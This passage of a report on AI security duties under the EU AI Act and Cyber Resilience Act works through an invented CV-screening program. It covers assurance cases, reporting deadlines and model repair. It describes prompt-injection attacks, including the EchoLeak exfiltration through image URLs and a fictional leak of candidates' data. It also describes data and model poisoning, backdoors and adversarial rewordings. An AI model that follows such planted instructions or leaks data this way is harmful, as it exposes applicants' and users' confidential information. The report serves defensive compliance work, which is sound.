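Their example was an attack that uses unusual combinations of characters to make a language model swear or reveal hidden instructions. Engineers could start with a simple filter for suspicious characters, then adjust it to the model, and finally retrain the model, which is more robust but expensive. The team also recorded how attacks, defences, sources and legal duties relate to each other. When somebody publishes a new attack, engineers can use these links to find the parts of the argument it affects.

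The paper describes research in progress and does not test whether such a file would help an assessor. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues concede that people still have to write the arguments by hand, which makes it hard to keep up with changes in the law or the attacks. Their example is also less convincing now, because adaptive attacks run by Nasr and colleagues in 2025 got past every filter they tested. But the notation lets a manufacturer that relies on a filter enter "an attacker who knows the filter can reword the text" as a counterclaim, which the manufacturer then has to answer.

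The manufacturer writes the part of the file that covers doubts, and it has an obvious interest in keeping that part short. It could instead pay an outsider to write it and include the text unedited.

### The guiding questions for recruitment systems

Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the AI Act into a checklist for recruitment systems, with 94 items and 488 questions. The developers answer the questions with evidence such as test results or design documents, and the assessment has to show that every item is satisfied.

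The 21 questions on Article 15(5) include one for each of its five verbs, from "prevent" to "control". Others ask about:

- how the provider notices patterns in the data that suggest poisoning
- how it checks pre-trained components, and how it authenticates updates to them
- whether it protects the system against adversarial examples and "white-fonting", which is white text on a white background
- how often it runs automated penetration tests, which are simulated attacks, and who is responsible for them
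- which safeguards its contracts with model suppliers contain

Another question covers how the provider keeps poisoned data out of systems that continue to learn after the sale, including data that authorised staff have tampered with. This question goes further than Article 15(5), which mentions only unauthorised third parties.

A manufacturer that works through this list is unlikely to overlook an attack, but it could answer many of the questions with weak measures. One question does call for numerical indicators of cybersecurity, with thresholds and reasons. None of the 21 covers whether the testers knew the defences or adapted their attacks, so the maker of the CV-screening program should add that. It should also add questions about its training data, because the checklist is for systems that use another company's model without further training, and its data questions mostly concern test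 data. Punzi and colleagues have not yet studied whether companies that use the checklist produce better files.

They also describe a problem with supplier statements. Under Annex XII of the AI Act, the maker of a general-purpose model has to give companies that build on it only general information about the model, its development and the origin of its data. The AI Office and national authorities get a fuller account, including the training methods and the reasons for design choices. The company that has to prove its product secure may therefore know less about the model than the authority that checks the proof. The CV-screening manufacturer may not be entitled even to the general information, because Article 53 exempts most free and open-source models from both duties.

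Article 25 could help, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but makers of general-purpose models are not, even if they give their models away. It is hard to see how this will work for a model that anyone can download, since the publisher may not know who uses it and earns nothing from signing. The AI Office is supposed to recommend voluntary contract terms, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not published any yet. The manufacturer should at least write to the publisher with specific questions and file the reply, or a note that none came.

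### The case for the CV-screening program

The next table summarises the assurance case for the redesigned program. All the results are invented. Prompt injection has three rows because its possible harms need different evidence. A real file would also cover confidentiality attacks and model flaws, the other two entries in Article 15(5).

| Attack | Claim | Threat model | Measure | Evidence and result | Residual risk | Why not more |
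|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Poisoned records cannot reverse a suggestion that recruiters see | Up to 50 extra records in the training set | Vote of 250 models; no suggestion if the certified number is below 50 | Proof: holds for every suggestion shown, and 68% of CVs get one. Record of origin: employers signed all records | An attacker with more than 50 records | With a minimum of 100, only 15% of CVs would get a suggestion |
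| Model poisoning (weak) | The language model is the publisher's file, and a scan found no backdoor | An outsider, an intruder or the publisher | Signature check, scan, comparison with a second publisher's model | Record of origin: hash matches. Supplier statement: publisher filtered its web data. Test: none of 24,000 words made summaries favourable | A trigger that nobody tried | No scan can rule out every backdoor |
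| Adversarial example (weak) | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 reworded CVs turn "reject" into "invite" | An applicant who changes words but adds no qualification | Training on reworded CVs | Test: none of 3,000 automatic rewordings worked | Applicants who learn from failed attempts | A contest would cost too much |
| Direct injection | A recruiter cannot make the program email a CV | A recruiter who types or pastes any text | Email function that sends only ready-made messages | Proof: two reviewers traced the code | A recruiter who copies a CV by hand | Recruiters may read these CVs anyway |
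| Indirect injection, leak | No CV can make the program send out another candidate's file | Any applicant, with any number of CVs and full knowledge of the code | One reader per CV, ready-made messages, network rules | Proof: review of nine exits. Test: testers found a tenth, crash reports, which the manufacturer then closed | A bug in ordinary code or in the network rules | Removing email would leave the other exits open |
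| Indirect injection, ranking | Fewer than 2% of attackers get an invitation through hidden text | Outsiders with two weeks of practice and 20 CVs each | Visible text only, quoted lines, filter | Test: none of 149 testers succeeded | New techniques, and instructions in visible text | A stricter filter blocked 12% of honest CVs |

An assessor should first check that the evidence is about the right product. The test reports should give the hash of the version the testers attacked, so that anyone can compare it with the hash of the version on sale. If the hashes differ, the manufacturer has to show that the change could not have affected the results.

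The row on model poisoning is the weakest because it shows little more than that somebody looked for a backdoor. The code that restricts email limits the damage, so the main remaining danger is a trigger phrase that someone could buy to get a flattering summary. The manufacturer explains why no scan can be complete, but not why the program needs free-text summaries. The assessor should ask how well recruiters would work if they saw only a few values, such as years of experience, each next to the line of the CV that supports it. If they would work almost as well, the manufacturer would find it hard to justify keeping the summaries. The assessor should also ask how often the two publishers' models disagreed and what recruiters did when they saw the warning.

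The row on adversarial examples is based on 3,000 rewordings, but the manufacturer generated them all in advance, so the result applies only to applicants who don't learn from their failures. The manufacturer's only reason for stopping there was cost, which the Commission's guidance on the CRA does not accept as a justification on its own. The manufacturer had already recruited 149 people to attack the summaries and could have asked them to attack the classifier too. An assessor with no training in machine learning can ask whether any tester saw a result, changed the CV and tried again.

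The ranking test looks much better because its testers could adapt, but it may mostly have tested the PDF converter, since the program removes hidden text before the language model reads the CV. An applicant can instead put an instruction in ordinary black type on the fourth page, where a busy recruiter may not notice it. The test did not count such attempts. The assessor should ask for results with visible text, because without them the manufacturer has not shown that the product resists an attack any applicant could try.

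The failed test in the row on leaks counts in the manufacturer's favour, because it shows that the testers looked seriously and the company kept the report. It also shows that the list of exits was once incomplete, so the assessor should ask what would happen if the list still missed an eleventh exit. Network rules that block every connection not on the list are a good answer, provided somebody has tested them by trying to open such a connection.

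For direct injection, the assessor should check where the restriction on email is implemented. If it is in the code of the email function, the recruiter cannot override it with a prompt. If it is only in the language model's standing instructions, the claim to have a proof is wrong.

For data poisoning, the assessor needs somebody who can read the training code and confirm that the proof's conditions hold. The limit of 50 records also needs a better explanation, because the patient outsider with 100 doctored applications would exceed it. The manufacturer might reasonably reply that recruiters choose the labels and would reject many of those applications. The proof does not cover this argument, so the manufacturer would have to support it with figures on how many such applications recruiters accept.

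## What must happen when an attack succeeds after sale?

If an attacker gets the CV-screening program to leak a file, the manufacturer must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The CRA also requires the manufacturer to tell its users, repair the program "without delay" and update the evidence file. The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, and the repair duty will apply from 11 December 2027. Both duties are harder to meet for a model than for ordinary software, because an attack on a model may leave no trace and there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

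### What the manufacturer has to report

Article 14 of the CRA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is *actively exploited* if there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. According to the preamble, a *severe incident* affects the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance in a way that could put users at greater risk, such as when an intruder inserts malicious code into the channel for security updates. The incident is severe if it could weaken the product's protection of sensitive or important data or functions, or could bring malicious code into the product or a user's network.

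| | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

Switching off a function is a "mitigating" measure, so a manufacturer that switches off an AI function on the first day and then spends six weeks retraining the model must file its final report four weeks before the retraining is finished.

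The manufacturer files each notification once, on a platform run by ENISA. The notification goes to ENISA and to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. According to the European Union's page on reporting, that CSIRT passes it on without delay to the CSIRTs of other countries where the product is on sale, but may wait if there are good security reasons. A manufacturer that cannot yet stop an injection has such a reason and should tell the CSIRT. The CSIRTs also inform the market surveillance authorities, which may then ask for the evidence file. Under Article 17, notifying does not by itself increase the manufacturer's liability. Companies with fewer than 50 employees cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but the maker of the CV-screening program has 150 employees, so it can be fined.

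The next table applies these definitions to attacks on the program. The answers are interpretations, because Article 14 does not mention attacks on models.

| Event | Must the manufacturer notify? |
|---|---|
| An applicant's injection makes the program send out another candidate's file | Yes, as an actively exploited vulnerability |
| Applicants use a trigger phrase that somebody planted in the training data | Yes, as an actively exploited vulnerability |
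| An intruder replaces the classifier's weights in the cloud service | Yes, as a severe incident, even if no customer has suffered yet |
| A hired tester finds a new way to get a file out | No, because the preamble exempts good-faith testing |
| A scan finds a backdoor in the downloaded model, but nobody has used it | No, but the manufacturer must tell whoever maintains the model |

A flattering summary is harder to classify. The definition of an actively exploited vulnerability sets no minimum harm, so read literally it covers a single applicant who uses hidden text to get a flattering summary. However, the preamble refers to a "security breach" that affects users or other people, and one flattering summary does not seem to qualify. The manufacturer could sensibly notify the authorities once for each technique that works, rather than for each CV. In doubtful cases, it can also notify them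 voluntarily under Article 15, which covers vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses.

No notification about an AI product appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how many there have been, because the authorities must keep notifications confidential. ENISA's first report on trends is due by September 2028.

### When a manufacturer "becomes aware" of an injection

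The deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026), the European Commission's July 2026 guidance treats a manufacturer as aware once an initial assessment has given it a "reasonable degree of certainty" that somebody is exploiting the vulnerability or that a severe incident has compromised the product. Under the Commission's March draft, the manufacturer must start this assessment immediately when it sees a suspicious event or hears of one from someone else.

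Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* is stricter, saying that a customer complaint or a media report "starts the clock". The two versions differ by the time the initial assessment takes. A manufacturer that reports within 24 hours of the complaint will be on time under either.

A break-in often leaves traces such as a failed login or a crash, but a successful prompt injection may leave only a summary that looks normal. The manufacturer could remain unaware of the attack for years and so have nothing to report, which seems to reward companies that don't look for attacks. The duties to log activity, test regularly and detect attacks reduce that reward, but a manufacturer can't tell from a log of function calls that a summary is too favourable.

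The manufacturer can become more certain by rerunning a suspicious CV. Suppose a recruiter complains about a glowing summary, and an engineer finds white text in the CV. The engineer runs the CV 20 times with the hidden text and 20 times without, because the model's answers vary. If 16 summaries are favourable with the text and only 4 without it, chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction about once in 5,500 such comparisons. That is surely a reasonable degree of certainty that the text works. The white text is also good evidence of intent, since honest applicants have little reason to hide text.

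The manufacturer should write down when and why it reached this conclusion. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the reporting platform does not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so the proof has to come from the manufacturer's own records.

### EchoLeak

The best-known vulnerability of this kind is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security made public in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a user's emails, chats and files. An outsider could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a question from the user, the instructions could make it put confidential information into a web address. The user's software then opened that address automatically to load an image, without the user clicking on anything. Anything Copilot could retrieve for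 that user was potentially exposed.

Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in the public list of software vulnerabilities, described it as "AI command injection" and rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Since a prompt injection can be listed like any other software vulnerability, it is hard for a manufacturer to argue that such attacks are merely a property of language models. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but it published few details of the fix.

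For the attack to work, the email had to get past a filter for injections, the address had to get past a filter for links, and the user's software had to load the image. Blocking any one of these steps stops that particular leak. Blocking the last is the most reliable because ordinary code decides which addresses the software may open, but the model remains as easy to mislead as before.

Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Even if the CRA's reporting duty had applied at the time, it would not have required notification of a flaw that researchers found in good faith and nobody exploited. The notifications authorities receive will therefore leave out some of the most instructive cases.

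### What it means to repair a model

The CRA sets no fixed deadline for repairs, as Garberding notes. Part II of Annex I requires the manufacturer to provide security updates free of charge and, where technically feasible, separately from new functions. Once an update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and what users should do. It may postpone publication in justified cases until users have had a chance to install the update.

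Some attacks delivered through models have an ordinary fix. CMS reports that researchers found around 100 models on a large download site that ran malicious code when loaded. Replacing such a file with a clean one removes the code but does not undo anything the code has already done to the computer.

The fastest repair for a prompt injection is to block the wording that worked. This stops people who copy the text, but not those who rephrase it. It is a reasonable first step, but a manufacturer that does nothing more has not remedied the vulnerability. Removing a permission or blocking an outbound data channel can be just as fast, and it lasts longer because no wording can then cause that harm. However, customers lose a function. Fine-tuning the model keeps the function but only makes similar attacks rarer.

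For data poisoning, the manufacturer can try machine unlearning instead of full retraining. One simple method reverses the training step from the start of this report, so that it raises the loss on the bad examples instead of lowering it:

θ ← θ + η ∇L_bad(θ)

Here L_bad is the average loss on the known poisoned examples. The program usually alternates this with normal training on clean examples, so that the model does not forget its task. The model then fits the poisoned examples less well, but it is not guaranteed to match a model that never trained on them. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several unlearning methods against three types of poisoning in image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poison, even with relatively large amounts of computing time, and the team concluded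 that unlearning offered limited benefit over retraining.

The manufacturer has a better option with the CV classifier because it consists of 250 separately trained models. Suppose the manufacturer discovers 30 poisoned applications. At most 30 models were trained on any of them, so the manufacturer deletes the records and retrains only those models. At 1.5 minutes each, the time Levine and Feizi reported for their photographs, this takes 45 minutes, compared with more than six hours for all 250. The result is exactly the classifier the manufacturer would have had without the 30 records. If the manufacturer has overlooked another ten, the certified number for each CV still applies to them.

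The manufacturer can't repair a backdoor in the downloaded language model that way, because it doesn't have the training data. It can fine-tune the model, which may not remove the backdoor, or replace it. When it reports the flaw to whoever maintains the model, Article 13(6) of the CRA also requires it to share any fix it has developed. According to the European Commission's draft, this duty covers flaws in the component itself but not those that arise from how the manufacturer has integrated it. A backdoor is a flaw in the model itself, so the duty applies. A leak through prompt injection usually depends on what the product lets the model do, and in that case the draft only encourages manufacturers to share what they have learned.

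### One incident, hour by hour

The following incident is invented. In January 2028 the manufacturer releases version 1.4 of the CV-screening program, which adds a popular function. A language model reads the summaries of up to ten candidates and writes a comparison, which the recruiter's computer displays as a formatted page with images. The manufacturer treats this as a minor update and repeats only its old tests, which the program passes.

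| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 14 March, 08:10 | An employer's IT department reports that a recruiter's computer has requested images from an unknown address, with candidates' names in the request |
| 09:00 | The engineer on duty opens the message and finds that the requests began when the recruiter opened a comparison |
| 11:30 | The engineer finds an instruction in small print on the fourth page of a CV, and replays the CV on an isolated copy of the program. The names of three invented candidates go out |
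| 11:40 | The engineer records the time and the reasons for concluding that an attacker is exploiting the program |
| 12:00 | The manufacturer switches off comparisons for all customers through the cloud service |
| 15:00 | It submits the early warning, listing the countries where the program is on sale |
| 16:30 | It informs the employer, and tells all other customers why comparisons have stopped |
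| Wednesday 15 March | A search of the logs finds six similar CVs at four employers, affecting 212 candidates |
| Thursday 16 March | It submits the fuller notification, a day before the deadline |
| Tuesday 28 March | The final report is due, 14 days after the manufacturer switched off the function |

The manufacturer became aware at 11:30 at the latest. An authority might argue for 09:00, by which time the engineer had seen candidates' names in requests to a stranger's address. The choice has no effect here because the early warning went out within seven hours of the complaint. The time of awareness would matter if the complaint had arrived on a Friday evening and nobody had read it until Monday, because the Commission's draft emphasises prompt assessment.

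The manufacturer has to say in its notification that the count of 212 candidates is a minimum, because some employers had opted out of logging. The CRA requires it to inform the employers, as users of the program, but not the candidates whose details leaked. Under EU data protection law, the employers may have to notify the data protection authority and the candidates, so they need the names from the manufacturer quickly.

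The cause was the same as in EchoLeak. The comparison model saw several candidates' details together with text from a stranger, and the recruiter's computer would open any image address the model wrote. The original design, with one CV per reader and no images, ruled out both. The network rules did not help because they covered only the cloud service, and the request came from the recruiter's computer. The proof in the evidence file was still correct for version 1.0, but it did not cover version 1.4, which the manufacturer was selling.

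To repair the product, the manufacturer has ordinary code build the comparison from the fixed values each reader returns, such as years of experience, and removes images from the page. Blocking the six CVs would have been a poor repair. The new version takes three weeks.

### When an update counts as a "substantial modification"

Under the CRA, a substantially modified product counts as a new product and needs a new conformity assessment before the manufacturer supplies it. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the July guidance lists questions for deciding whether an update is substantial: whether it adds interfaces, communication channels or outside dependencies, whether it makes new attacks possible, and whether it significantly changes the likelihood or impact of attacks the manufacturer has already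 considered.

Version 1.4 was a substantial modification by this test because it made possible a new attack that the original risk assessment had not considered. The size of the change is irrelevant. In one example from the European Commission's draft, adding a "remember me" option for logins is a substantial modification because it stores login data that somebody could steal. Bundling the comparison with a security patch would not have changed the result, since under the CRA's preamble it doesn't matter how a change is packaged.

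Security updates usually don't count as substantial modifications. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes the final guidance as saying that an update is not a substantial modification if it neither changes the intended purpose nor introduces new risks, "even where that update may introduce significant technical changes". This matters for AI products because retraining can change every weight in a model. The table applies the test to some possible updates.

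| Update to the CV-screening program | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Switching off comparisons | No, because it only removes a risk |
| Retraining 30 of the 250 models without poisoned records | Probably not |
| Fine-tuning the language model to resist injections | Probably not, if tests reveal no new weakness |
| Replacing the language model with one from another publisher | Possibly, because the new model may have its own backdoors and weaknesses |
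| Moving the language model to another company's servers | Probably, because CVs now go to an outside service |
| Letting the program reject candidates without a recruiter | Yes, because its intended purpose changes |

Under the guidance, whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends on purpose and risk, not on the technique used. CMS calls fine-tuning a "strong indicator" of a substantial modification, which is right for a company that adapts somebody else's finished product to a new task but too broad as a general rule. A manufacturer that fine-tunes its own model to close a vulnerability, and can show that it has introduced no new one, has a good case for the exemption.

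Planning an update in advance can also keep it from counting as substantial. In another example from the draft, a messaging app adds group chats that the original risk assessment had already covered, so the update is not substantial. The AI Act's own definition also excludes changes that the provider planned in its initial assessment. The maker of the CV-screening program can therefore describe its twice-yearly retraining in the first version of the file, with limits that each new classifier must meet. The same update may still be substantial under one definition but not the other.

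After a substantial modification, the manufacturer may reuse tests and documents for the parts that the change does not affect, but it has to show that those parts are unaffected. For a product first sold before 11 December 2027, the draft guidance required the whole modified product to comply with the CRA. According to the law firm Orrick, the final guidance dropped this requirement.

### Which evidence survives an update

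The manufacturer must keep the risk assessment and technical documentation current even when an update is minor. How much of the evidence it must replace depends on what the evidence was about.

A proof about code remains valid as long as the code and the conditions around it stay the same. If the manufacturer replaces the language model, the email function still sends only ready-made messages, because the proof never depended on the model. The proof lapsed in version 1.4, although nobody had changed the email function, because the update added an exit that was not on the list. Every release therefore needs a new check of the list, which takes only hours.

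The program calculates a new certificate for each CV the classifier processes, so nobody has to renew the certificates. An engineer only has to confirm that the training code still meets the conditions for the proof.

Test results about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest. The contest with 149 testers covered only version 1.0. Suppose each later update has a 5 per cent chance, independently of the others, of pushing the share of successful attackers above the manufacturer's limit. After 12 updates, the chance that at least one has done this is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. The manufacturer can rarely afford a contest for every update, so it has to decide in advance which changes require one. Replacing the language model should require a new contest. After a small correction to the standing instructions, it may be enough to rerun all known attacks and have a few testers try the new version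 for a week.

Rerunning old attacks is not enough in the long run, even if the product never changes. According to Orrick, the guidance says that manufacturers must regularly review whether new threats require different tests, and may not mechanically repeat the same ones. After the March incident, the maker of the CV-screening program has to add tests in which one applicant's text reaches a model with access to other candidates' details. The maker should also run these tests on the program's older functions, in case any of them has the same flaw.
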